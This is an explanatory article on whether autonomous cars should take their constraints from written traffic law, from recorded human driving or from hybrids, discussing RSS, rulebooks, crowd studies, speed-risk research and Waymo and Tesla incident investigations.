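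Training a driving system on the rules has an advantage over only checking its actions against them. Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning* that a system whose forbidden actions are replaced with safe ones never learns the rules. Its behavior could change unpredictably if the check were removed.

### Fitting the numbers to drivers

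People can also write a rule and use driving data to set its parameters. The minimum gap in Mobileye's RSS, for example, depends on how hard the car in front might brake, and *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) says such settings determine a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

The engineering society IEEE published a standard on these assumptions, IEEE 2846, in 2022. Developers who follow it must assume a maximum braking rate for a vehicle ahead, a maximum speed for a pedestrian and so on, but the standard gives symbols instead of values. IEEE (2022) explains in an overview that the assumptions cover "reasonably foreseeable" behavior, meaning behavior that is technically possible and has a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Driving data are an obvious way to measure that rate. According to the overview, regulations at the time contained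 only two such values. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping treats any need to brake harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency, and a German regulation lets developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s².

The table shows how much the result of the earlier RSS example depends on the hardest braking expected from the car in front. Only that value changes; both cars still travel at 25 m/s, with a half-second reaction time. The two Ann Arbor rows are calculated backwards from the highway headways that Huang and colleagues recorded there.

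| Basis for the value | Hardest braking in front | Minimum gap | Headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest 2.5% of headways in Ann Arbor | 5.4 m/s² | 11 m | 0.44 s |
| Earlier RSS example | 8 m/s² | 30 m | 1.2 s |
| Average headway in Ann Arbor | 9.3 m/s² | 36 m | 1.42 s |
| German regulation | 10 m/s² | 38 m | 1.5 s |

A developer who fitted the rule to the shortest headways would be assuming that the car in front never brakes harder than 5.4 m/s², though most cars can. Recordings of how closely people follow show how much risk those people accept, and a developer who fits the rule to them copies that choice. Recordings of how hard vehicles brake don't have this problem, because they are evidence of what others may do. Someone who wants codified rules could accept using the braking data and still reject using the following distances.

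Even with good measurements, someone has to decide which events are rare enough for the car to ignore. A review of 30 documents that accompanied the IEEE standard includes an average speed of 1.5 m/s for pedestrians at a crosswalk without signals and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker. A person five metres from the car's path would reach it in 3.3 seconds at the lower speed and in 0.4 seconds at the higher one. A car that allowed for sprinters would have to drive very slowly past every pavement with people on it. IEEE's working group has since published guidance on choosing values, with a warning that following it does not guarantee a safe system.

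Several teams have tried to fit RSS to local driving. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a German rule of thumb, "halber Tacho" (half the speedometer), under which a car at 100 km/h should stay 50 metres back. With the paper's chosen values, the RSS formula gives about 48 metres at that speed, and 21 metres at 50 km/h, where the rule of thumb gives 25.

*RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) fits RSS settings to recordings from Los Angeles, using ordinary driving as well as dangerous moments so that it does not need many crashes. *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021) tests original and modified versions of RSS on 6,146 recorded scenes from Shanghai. Only 223 of these were safety-critical, although such scenes matter most for setting a safety margin.

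Values that suit one road can be badly wrong on another. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that the wide range of driving conditions makes it hard to keep the RSS guarantee without restricting the car too much. If the rear car in the 30-metre example is on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², while the car in front is on dry tarmac, the minimum gap rises to 143 metres. A car using settings from dry-weather recordings would be more than 100 metres too close.

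### Rulebooks and the delivery truck

Filling in numbers doesn't settle which rule gives way when two conflict. A rulebook does, through the order of priority it gives its rules.

Suppose a car comes up behind a delivery truck stopped beside a solid line. The oncoming lane is empty. The car can wait 300 seconds for the truck to leave, or pass in 5 seconds by driving over 12 metres of the line. Suppose also that the road is somewhere without the exception in Britain's rule 129, which would allow the car to pass, and that a rule forbids obstructing traffic for more than 60 seconds.

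| Rule | Measure | Wait | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not collide | Severity of impact | 0 | 0 |
| Do not cross a solid line | Metres crossed | 0 | 12 |
| Do not obstruct for over 60 s | Seconds beyond 60 | 240 | 0 |
| Make progress | Seconds lost | 300 | 5 |

With the rules in this order, the planner compares the options from the top and stops at the first difference. Both options score zero on collisions. Waiting scores better on the solid-line rule, so the car waits, and it would do so even if the delivery took three hours. If somebody moves the obstruction rule above the line rule and changes nothing else, the first difference is 240 seconds of obstruction against none, and the car passes.

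In a planner that adds up weighted penalties, a long enough delay always justifies crossing the line, whereas under a strict order no delay does unless a higher rule makes it count. Suppose there is no obstruction rule and each metre of line counts as much as *w* seconds of delay. The penalty is then 12*w* + 5 for passing and 300 for waiting, so the car passes if *w* is below about 24.6.

The 60-second threshold also affects what the car does. If the car expects the truck to leave after 50 seconds, waiting wouldn't break the obstruction rule, but pulling out would break the line rule, so the car waits under both orders. A legislature could set the threshold, or a developer could measure how long drivers wait behind a stopped truck before they pull out.

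Censi and colleagues also allow a rulebook to leave rules unranked. If it doesn't rank the line rule against the obstruction rule, neither waiting nor passing counts as better, and the manufacturer may choose. They see this as an advantage because a regulator can then fix only the priorities that matter to the public. A manufacturer may rank rules that the regulator left open, merge rules of equal rank or add new ones at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes can reverse a preference that the original rulebook settled.

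Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks at nuTonomy, a self-driving company whose software used about 15 rules in a limited area. They estimated that covering all of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals". Engineers tend to write the highest-priority rules by hand, such as one that minimises the kinetic energy transferred to people in a crash. Low-priority rules can be derived from observed driving.

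Learning a value such as the clearance from a parked vehicle can compromise safety even when the safety rules rank higher. Censi and colleagues argue that the ranking always prevents this, even if somebody has tampered with the data. But the car applies the collision rule to outcomes it predicts, and its predictions can be wrong. A car that has learned to pass parked vehicles with 30 centimetres to spare has little room left if a door opens.

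### Asking people which violation is worse

Researchers can ask people which of two imperfect manoeuvres they prefer, instead of recording how they drive. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) did this in *The Reasonable Crowd* at Motional, another self-driving company. They simulated 92 traffic scenarios, each driven in several ways, for a total of 576 drives. Sixty-five people watched pairs of videos and chose the more reasonable driving in each pair. All of them had reported more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and passed a test. They made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs.

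The researchers scored each drive on 14 rules, from avoiding collisions with pedestrians to staying in lane. The average drive broke four of them, so most comparisons involved a trade-off. Experts had ranked the rules in a rulebook without seeing the crowd's answers. The researchers compared the rulebook's choices with those of models trained on those answers.

| | Agreement with the crowd's overall preference |
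|---|---|
| Typical (median) participant | 84.1% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Experts' rulebook, on pairs it could rank | 78.9% |
| Decision tree | 76.4% |

A random forest's choices are hard to explain because they combine the votes of many decision trees. Logistic regression adds up weighted violations. The rulebook did about as well as the interpretable models, although it wasn't trained on crowd data. It couldn't rank 118 of the pairs, and when a small decision tree ranked those, overall agreement was 78.4 per cent.

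On pairs where more than nine in ten participants made the same choice, the random forest matched that choice 93.3 per cent of the time and the rulebook with its decision tree 86.8 per cent. In one pair where the rulebook differed from the participants, a car could either pass far too close to a vehicle on its right or stray slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 participants preferred the slight stray. The rulebook ranked the close pass as better because it gave higher priority to staying on the correct side of the road.

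Helou and colleagues suggest letting the car ignore breaches of a higher-ranked rule that fall below a threshold learned from data. With a threshold of 15 metres for solid lines, the car behind the delivery truck would pass under either ordering of the rules. This would fix the near miss, but it would also give the written rule a tolerance based on public opinion, much like the few miles per hour over the limit that police allow drivers.

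The learned models made a worse error. In a pair where the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, both the random forest and the logistic regression ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, though 29 of 34 participants preferred hitting the vehicle. The rulebook could not make that error because avoiding pedestrians was its top rule. The random forest's better average is therefore a poor reason to trust it with the most important priorities.

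The crowd was most useful for finding faults in individual rules. Its answers suggested that the required distance from pedestrians on the pavement was too large, and that the distance from pedestrians on the road should increase more with speed. They also showed that no rule covered giving way at crosswalks.

The simulated roads had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the weather was always sunny. Some videos didn't show clearly whether a collision had occurred. Helou and colleagues also did not learn a new order of priority from the answers, although they propose doing so. Fourteen rules form 91 pairs to rank, and the 200 rules that Censi and colleagues expected would form 19,900, so experts could hardly rank every pair.

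### Principles for exceptional situations

Some lawyers and engineers would rather take the priorities from existing law than from a crowd. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise the Moral Machine, an MIT project that asked the public whom a car should kill in an unavoidable crash. American participants tended to prefer that the victims be elderly, obese or people with criminal records. D'Amato and colleagues argue that traffic law and court decisions already amount to a social contract, and they derive four principles from it:

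- The car owes a duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may set aside a traffic rule to avoid an imminent collision if no lawful action would avoid it, following the rule would cause greater harm, and breaking it breaches no duty to anyone else.
- Otherwise it must obey explicit traffic rules.
- Where a rule calls for judgement, the car should choose manoeuvres that keep traffic moving, as long as they create no unreasonable risk.

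The permission to break a rule follows the necessity defence, which American courts use to excuse some offences that prevent a greater harm. D'Amato and colleagues quote a Californian judge who said that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

The delivery truck threatens nobody, so if the law explicitly bans crossing the line, the car has to wait. If the law lets drivers cross to get round an "obstruction", the car may treat a double-parked vehicle as one and pass when it is safe. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict obedience will sometimes slow traffic, but say a developer who thinks a rule is pointless should take it up with regulators instead of letting the car ignore it. They add that legislators could then change how cars drive by changing the law, which works only partly with people, as the Welsh speed limit showed.

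One way to build principles such as the duty of care into a planner is to define three zones around the car. Other road users who enter the outermost zone can make the ride uncomfortable. The middle zone marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care, and the innermost marks a collision, with some allowance for sensor error. The size of the middle zone depends partly on what others can reasonably be expected to do, which a developer could estimate from driving data.

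That size can determine whether a car hits a pedestrian. In an example from D'Amato and colleagues, a pedestrian steps in front of a car on a road with a double yellow line. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line and misses the pedestrian. If another vehicle is coming and would end up inside the middle zone, the car must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even if it hits the pedestrian. The rule applies even where the two vehicles would have passed without touching, and with a slightly smaller zone the car would have swerved and hit nobody. D'Amato and colleagues recognise that an overcautious zone can rule out useful escapes, and they consider the RSS distance larger than the law requires.

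### Rewarding obedience and imitation together

Engineers can also build written rules into the network's training. An early version by Talamini and colleagues used no human data. They trained 40 simulated cars on a reward equal to each car's speed, as a share of the maximum, minus one point for every rule it was breaking. The three rules were to slow down at junctions, leave room to stop and keep right. These cars crashed less than cars trained on speed alone, but they drove more slowly, and heavy traffic became congested. They could still learn to break a rule when doing so increased their total reward, for example by avoiding a crash, and the researchers describe the rules as guidelines rather than obligations.

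In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026), Dagda, Asodia and colleagues from the University of Surrey and George Washington University add imitation to the reward. They used a model that takes a camera image and text and produces throttle and steering commands with an explanation. They first trained it to copy an expert driver, using about 20,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA.

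In the second stage, the model proposed four actions for each scene. A simple model of the car's motion predicted the result of each action, and a program checked it against three parts of the Highway Code: adapting speed to conditions, leaving a safe following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. Each rule that applied scored +1 if the action kept it and −1 if the action broke it. The reward was

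reward = average rule score + 0.05 × share of rules kept − (distance from the expert's action)²

Suppose only the speed rule applies, the road is icy, and the expert uses half throttle, which is too fast. Copying the expert exactly scores −1. Using a tenth of full throttle obeys the rule and scores 1 + 0.05 − 0.4² = 0.89, so the model learns to depart from the expert.

The reward does not always favor following a rule, though. If all three rules apply, correcting one breach adds only about 0.68 to the reward, and a change in throttle of more than 0.83 would reduce the reward by more than that. By the definition used earlier, the rules here are objectives with large penalties rather than constraints, because nothing prevents the trained model from breaking them.

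The researchers tested the model on about 3,600 new images. The results below are for the best of the three training methods they compared.

| | After imitation | After training on both |
|---|---|---|
| All rule checks passed | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Safe speed on icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
| Slowing to give way to pedestrians | 0% | 100% |
| Following distance (from −1 to +1) | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The model's overall pass rate of almost 93 per cent had hidden the fact that it never slowed when it had to give way to a pedestrian. This was probably because the expert it imitated did not always obey the rules either, as Dagda and colleagues note in discussing the icy roads. Written rules corrected this fault, which the model had learned by imitation. Following distance barely improved, perhaps because it depends on what other vehicles do next and not on a single decision to slow down.

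However, the expert was an automated program that steered along a planned route and reacted to red lights and obstacles. The study therefore combined written rules with driving data from a rule-based program, and cannot show how well the method would correct human drivers' habits.

The test was also offline, so the model predicted actions for recorded images but never drove the car, and its mistakes could not build up over time. The best version braked in 38.7 per cent of its decisions while driving straight, compared with about 30 per cent for the other two, and accelerated in only 4 per cent. Braking helps a car to pass all three checks, and the reward did not count whether it reached its destination, so a car that kept slowing down for no reason could score well.

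The same program supplied the reward in training and scored the test. It relied on a vision model to recognise features such as ice, so any mistake by that model would affect both. This may have happened with the icy roads. Dagda and colleagues describe collecting their data in clear and rainy weather, so some of the "icy" roads may only have been wet. The 100 per cent score shows that the driving model learned to meet the program's criteria, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned to drive safely on ice.

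It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the rules. The second stage continued to reward imitation, and the average throttle error fell from 47 to 19 per cent, so the model was still learning to copy the expert. When the researchers dropped the rule on giving way from the reward, violations of that rule rose from 0 to 6.1 per cent. But they rose almost as much, to 5.4 per cent, when only the speed rule was missing. The researchers did not train a version for just as long without any rules, which would have been the most useful comparison.

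### Whether a hybrid hides the hard choice

The main objection to combining written rules with driving data is that it only makes the difficult decision less visible. A company can truthfully say that its car follows traffic laws and learns from good drivers, but a customer still won't know whether the car will wait behind a stopped truck or pass it. That depends on which of two rules takes priority, and someone at the company may have made that choice as a routine matter.

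But every car that meets the truck must either cross the solid line or wait. A car trained purely by imitation does roughly what the recorded drivers did, and engineers cannot point to where it ranks obeying the line against avoiding delay. In a rulebook, that ranking is written down, so a regulator can read it, ask for the opposite order and work out in advance what will change. Censi and colleagues want national regulations to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate, rather than leaving them to engineers.

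Legislators could manage a debate over how to rank 200 rules, because Censi and colleagues expected their 200 to fall into about a dozen groups. That makes 66 pairs of groups to rank instead of 19,900 pairs of rules. Legislators would also need to examine the measures and thresholds, since the 60 seconds in the obstruction rule and the size of the duty-of-care zone can affect the outcome as much as the ranking does.

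A regulator can inspect a written order of priorities only if the company discloses it, and other kinds of hybrid are harder to inspect even when disclosed. A number fitted to drivers' behavior is easy to read, but a regulator also has to know which drivers it came from and how much risk they were taking. Waymo's public accounts don't make clear whether its validation layer is strict or lenient about solid lines. In the Surrey design, a single visible number sets the balance between rules and imitation, but the trained network contains no list of priorities, so a regulator would have to test the car behind a delivery truck to find out what it does there.

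## Which source makes driving safer

A car that copies other drivers will usually go faster than one that obeys the speed limit. But a car that obeys the limit moves at a different speed from the traffic around it, which some people consider more dangerous than speeding.

### The cost of extra speed

Suppose a child steps into the road 26.5 metres ahead of a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². A driver going 30 mph stops just short of the child, but one going 36 mph hits the child at about 24 mph.

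An automated car that reacts in 0.3 seconds could stop from 36 mph in about 23 metres and miss the child. This is a reasonable argument for letting automated cars keep up with faster traffic. But from 30 mph, the same car would stop in 17 metres, so it would also miss a child who stepped out much closer.

Road-safety researchers estimate the effect on a whole road with the power model:

crashes after ÷ crashes before = (average speed after ÷ average speed before)^exponent

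The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson used an exponent of 4 for fatal crashes and 2 for all crashes that injure someone. The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik re-estimated the exponents from many more studies in 2009 and updated them with colleagues in 2019.

| Estimate | Exponent | Effect of a 5% rise in average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes, urban roads (Elvik, 2009) | 2.6 | 14% more |
| Fatal crashes (Nilsson) | 4 | 22% more |
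| Fatal crashes, rural roads and motorways (Elvik, 2009) | 4.1 | 22% more |
| Fatal crashes (Elvik and colleagues, 2019) | about 5.5 | 31% more |
| Injury crashes (Nilsson) | 2 | 10% more |
| Injury crashes (Elvik and colleagues, 2019) | about 3.9 | 21% more |

With an exponent of 4, a 5 per cent rise in speed multiplies fatal crashes by 1.05⁴, or about 1.22, so a road network with 100 fatal crashes a year would have about 122. Estimates of the exponent differ a lot, but even with the lowest, the percentage rise in fatal crashes is more than twice the percentage rise in speed.

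A car that obeys the speed limit slightly lowers the average speed of traffic, while one that matches the surrounding cars leaves it unchanged. In 2005, Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate estimated that Britain would have 20 per cent fewer injury crashes and 37 per cent fewer fatal ones if no vehicle could exceed the limit. They studied speed limiters for human drivers, but a fleet of automated cars that followed the legal limits would have much the same effect on speed.

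That estimate assumes that every vehicle complies, but automated cars will share the road with people who speed for years to come. The table applies an exponent of 4 to the average speed on a highway with a 55 mph limit, assuming that human drivers all do 64 and automated cars do 55 without slowing them down.

| Share of cars that obey the limit | Average speed | Predicted fatal crashes | Spread of speeds (standard deviation) |
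|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 mph | no change | 0 mph |
| 10% | 63.1 mph | 6% fewer | 2.7 mph |
| 50% | 59.5 mph | 25% fewer | 4.5 mph |
| 100% | 55 mph | 45% fewer | 0 mph |

The predicted benefit grows steadily with the share of law-abiding cars, but speeds vary most when about half the cars are law-abiding. The power model has no separate term for this variation. If the variation itself causes many crashes, the middle rows overstate the benefit.

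### The case for keeping up with traffic

The claim that a wide spread of speeds is dangerous goes back to David Solomon of the US Bureau of Public Roads. In 1964, he compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers involved in crashes on main rural highways with the speeds of ordinary traffic there. Drivers near the average speed had the fewest crashes per mile driven. The rate was higher for much faster and much slower drivers, forming a U-shaped curve.

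Overtaking is a plausible explanation. If 1,000 vehicles an hour pass along a highway at 64 mph, there are about 16 of them on each mile. A car doing 55 mph gets overtaken about 140 times an hour, or once every 26 seconds. A car doing 73 mph overtakes others just as often. Ezra Hauer, a Canadian engineer, showed in 1971 that a driver near the middle of the range of speeds takes part in the fewest overtakings. Each overtaking carries some risk of a crash, although at 73 mph the driver has less time to react and a crash does more damage.

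Solomon's critics found two serious weaknesses. He took the speeds of the crashed cars from accident reports, which relied on people's estimates. His slow group also included vehicles that had slowed to turn, and turning across traffic is dangerous at any speed. When researchers in Indiana measured speeds with sensors in the road and left out turning vehicles, much of the extra risk of slow driving disappeared.

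A study in Adelaide in the 1990s avoided both problems. Craig Kloeden and colleagues reconstructed the speeds of cars in injury crashes, leaving out cars that were turning or slowing, and compared them with the speeds of other cars at the same places and times of day. In 60 km/h zones, the risk of such a crash roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit. Cars travelling below 60 km/h did not have a significantly higher risk than cars at 60.

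Another version of the claim rests on averages for American states. In 1985, the economist Charles Lave found that a state's death rate followed the spread of its drivers' speeds more closely than their average speed, and concluded that variation in speed causes deaths, rather than speed itself. But a state with a wide spread also has more very fast drivers. In 2002, the engineer Gary Davis showed that averages can produce Lave's pattern even if each driver's risk simply rises with speed.

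The evidence that faster driving causes more deaths is much stronger than the evidence that moderately slower driving does. A difference in speed could still matter on a fast road, particularly if the slow car is in an overtaking lane. Speeds routinely differ widely on British motorways, where heavy lorries have limiters set to 56 mph and many cars exceed 70. Drivers expect lorries to be slow and to keep mostly to the left. An automated car that obeys the limit could also keep to the slower lanes, as codified rules often require.

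### Cars that people hit from behind

An automated car that stops fully at a sign where other drivers roll through may surprise the driver behind. In most of the crashes that companies reported in California in 2019, a human driver hit the automated car from behind or from the side, which led Peng and colleagues to suspect that some of the cars were too cautious. But a high share of such crashes does not mean that they happen more often than they do with human-driven cars.

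Suppose human drivers have ten crashes per million miles, and are hit from behind in three of them. An automated car might also be hit from behind three times in that distance but have only one other crash. Rear impacts would then make up 75 per cent of its crashes, compared with 30 per cent for human drivers, even though it is hit from behind just as often and has four crashes instead of ten.

To test whether full stops cause rear impacts, researchers would need to know the number of impacts per stop and how suddenly the car braked. A legally required stop can be gradual and easy to anticipate, whereas a car that brakes hard for a shadow will surprise the driver behind even though no law required it to brake. Tavassoli and colleagues' measurements of human braking would help, since a car could slow down the way people do and still stop completely.

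Simulations could separate the two effects more cheaply than road tests if they included human drivers who sometimes fail to react. The simulation by Talamini and colleagues contained only automated cars, so it cannot show how people would respond to law-abiding cars among them. Althoff and Lösch used recordings of human traffic, but they tested following distance, not speed limits or stop signs.

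### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has far more driverless experience than any simulation of a few junctions can offer. According to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, the company had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with its benchmark for human drivers, Waymo reports:

- 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone
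- 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse
- 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians

Waymo's crash counts include crashes in which another driver hit its car. If its cars were so careful that people often drove into them and got hurt, the injury figure would include those injuries. A car can evidently differ from human drivers in many ways and still be involved in far fewer injuries.

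The record does not show how much of that improvement comes from obeying the law. Waymo's car combines behavior learned from drivers with codified rules, so both contributed to its record. It also has laser scanners and radar, sees in every direction at once, and never drives drunk or tired. Some of the drivers in the human benchmark were drunk, distracted or far over the speed limit. A car that copied only sober and attentive drivers might also beat that benchmark comfortably.

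Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, gave Sataua two more reasons for caution about Waymo's record. Waymo keeps changing its vehicles and software, so today's car may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Remote staff also help the cars when they encounter problems, so the record is partly due to people.

A fair test would use two versions of the same car, with the same sensors and on the same roads, and change only the source of the constraints. Suppose one version had one injury crash per million miles and the other had 1.2. Each version would have to drive about 430 million miles for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that rate,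 the combined 860 million miles would take more than eight years. Waymo's fleet has grown since, but few companies would keep two versions of their software unchanged for long enough to finish the test.

Tesla's published statistics can't provide the missing comparison, even though Full Self-Driving learns mainly from recorded drivers. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal listed several problems with the figures (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla compared its own crashes in which an airbag opened with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, which includes many milder crashes. It also compared fairly new Teslas with all cars on American roads, which are older on average and have fewer safety features.

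The senators also objected to how Tesla decides whether its system was involved in a crash. Tesla counts a crash if Full Self-Driving was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla therefore leaves out a crash if the driver took control ten seconds before it to deal with something the system did. Because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, outsiders can't calculate a crash rate themselves.

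Even with better statistics, any difference between the crash rates of Tesla's and Waymo's systems would reflect the supervision, the sensors and the choice of roads as well as the constraints. The Tesla system that customers use has a human supervisor who can prevent its mistakes, while Waymo's has none on board.

### Three reasons for breaking a rule

Individual violations can be more informative than totals because investigators can ask why each one happened. An automated car may lack the relevant rule, or it may have the rule but misread the scene. It may also have the rule, read the scene correctly and still break the rule because its design gives priority to something else, a result that engineers do not always foresee.

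A violation helps show whether written law or driving practice is safer only if the two would have led the car to behave differently. For example, both forbid driving at full speed into a lane where people are working, so a car that does this does not show which is safer.

Waymo's trouble with floods looks like a missing rule. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company describes cars on faster roads that detected a lane too deeply flooded to drive through and slowed down but did not stop. The sensors apparently worked, but the software's response was too weak. A codified rule against entering deep water would probably help, but so would learning from recordings of drivers who stopped and turned back.

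### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and children are getting on or off. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it. NHTSA says the car passed close to students who were getting off, then continued past the extended stop arm on the other side.

Waymo explained this fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software also had a feature to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car waited for a bus, the system sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and moved it out of the way. The feature was older, but the problem appeared only after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions.

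The car had the rule about school buses and had recognised the bus, but a faulty prediction triggered a second rule, which the design allowed to override the first. In a rulebook, engineers could rank "stay stopped for a school bus" above "do not obstruct priority vehicles", and the same faulty prediction would no longer make the car move. Waymo's remedy did essentially this. It reached all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, and Waymo reported 12 related citations but no collisions.

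The change in priority did not end the violations. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The ranking was irrelevant here because the car acted on a human's misreading of the scene.

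Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. A network trained on this recording without filtering would have five human examples of driving past and only one example of stopping, the Waymo's short wait. School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin school district recorded thousands of such violations in one school year, and that officials attribute the vast majority to human drivers.

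In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said it believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Even if that is true, many human drivers break the law around school buses, so the cars could be better than them and still break it too. The violation totals from Austin can't show which group is safer, because human drivers encounter far more buses than Waymo's cars do. A useful comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it encountered.

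In March 2026, another Waymo illegally passed an Austin school bus as children boarded. The NTSB added the incident to an investigation that began after the district reported more than 20 violations, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had worked.

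NHTSA found that most of the Waymo school bus incidents it had counted happened after the software update was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). In its query, NHTSA did not conclude that the update failed, and more driving, better reporting and mistakes by remote staff could all have added incidents after November 2025. But an explicit order of priority isn't enough if the car or its human helpers can't reliably recognise when a rule applies.

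### Waymo on California's freeways

Waymo's cars have also misread freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's explanation for the Bay Area cases, given in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), is that the system failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

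Those two explanations call for different remedies. If the car mistook the cones for debris, it needs better perception. If it recognised a closed lane and entered it to get away from another hazard, engineers need to reconsider the ranking. Waymo improved how its cars recognise construction zones, gave the zones more priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one.

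Waymo paused freeway rides in May and gradually resumed them from late July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. An officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

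On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways and called its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every state. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. When Potter reported this on 18 November, the DMV had set no timeline for deciding whether to lift the restriction.

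On 30 November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had since recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. The recall is a step towards meeting the DMV's conditions, but it doesn't lift the restriction.

The DMV's decision and Waymo's crash statistics are compatible. Waymo says the construction incident on Route 101 caused no collision or injury, so it would not count against an injury record. Waymo's cars may be very safe on most miles and still handle one unusual situation badly. A regulator who relied on injury totals would not detect that fault until somebody was hurt.

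The freeway incidents are poor evidence against either source of constraints. Ordinary drivers rarely enter coned-off lanes, and the law forbids it, so constraints from either source would keep the car out. But the incidents do show that both sources cover police directions poorly. The Munich junction rules leave out signals from police officers, and recordings of ordinary traffic contain few rolling police blocks for a network to learn from.

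### Tesla and red lights

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's supervised system, which about 2.9 million vehicles had, on 7 October 2025. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Most of the reports were of cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes.

In six of the reported crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and collided with another vehicle. At least some of the cars had stopped completely first. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted to address the problem.

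The repetition at Joppa suggests that the software misread the scene, perhaps by responding to a light meant for another lane. It is hard to explain as a habit learned from human drivers, who seldom cross a junction after stopping at a red light until the light changes. Learned habit could more easily explain a failure to stop before turning right on red, because so many drivers skip that stop that a network could easily have learned to do the same.

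On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for detailed data as part of its investigation. By then the agency had 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 crash reports from companies, some of which may describe the same events. For each alleged or confirmed crash, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and shows how the system classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether it classified them correctly, and what it planned to do.

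Those answers could distinguish between the possible causes. If the system classified a red light as green, it misread the scene. If it classified the light as red and still planned to cross, either it lacked the rule or something else outweighed the rule. The investigation is a preliminary evaluation, which is an early stage, and NHTSA has not decided whether the cars have a defect.

NHTSA also wants to know whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. A supervisor who expects the car to wait at a red light may not be ready to brake if it sets off. Predictability therefore matters to the supervisor as well as to people outside the car, and a car is easier to predict if it follows rules the supervisor knows.

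### Violations where law and practice differ

Sorting the incidents by cause leaves few that bear directly on the choice between law and practice.

| Incident | Likely cause | Would law and practice lead to different behavior? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo slows for a flooded lane but does not stop | Rule missing or too weak | No |
| Waymo passes ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Scene misread | No |
| Waymo enters coned-off lanes in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Scene misread, wrong priority, or both | No |
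| Waymo moves off from a school bus, autumn 2025 | Wrong priority after a faulty prediction | Sometimes, since many drivers pass buses |
| Waymo passes a school bus in Austin, January 2026 | Scene misread by a remote assistant | Sometimes |
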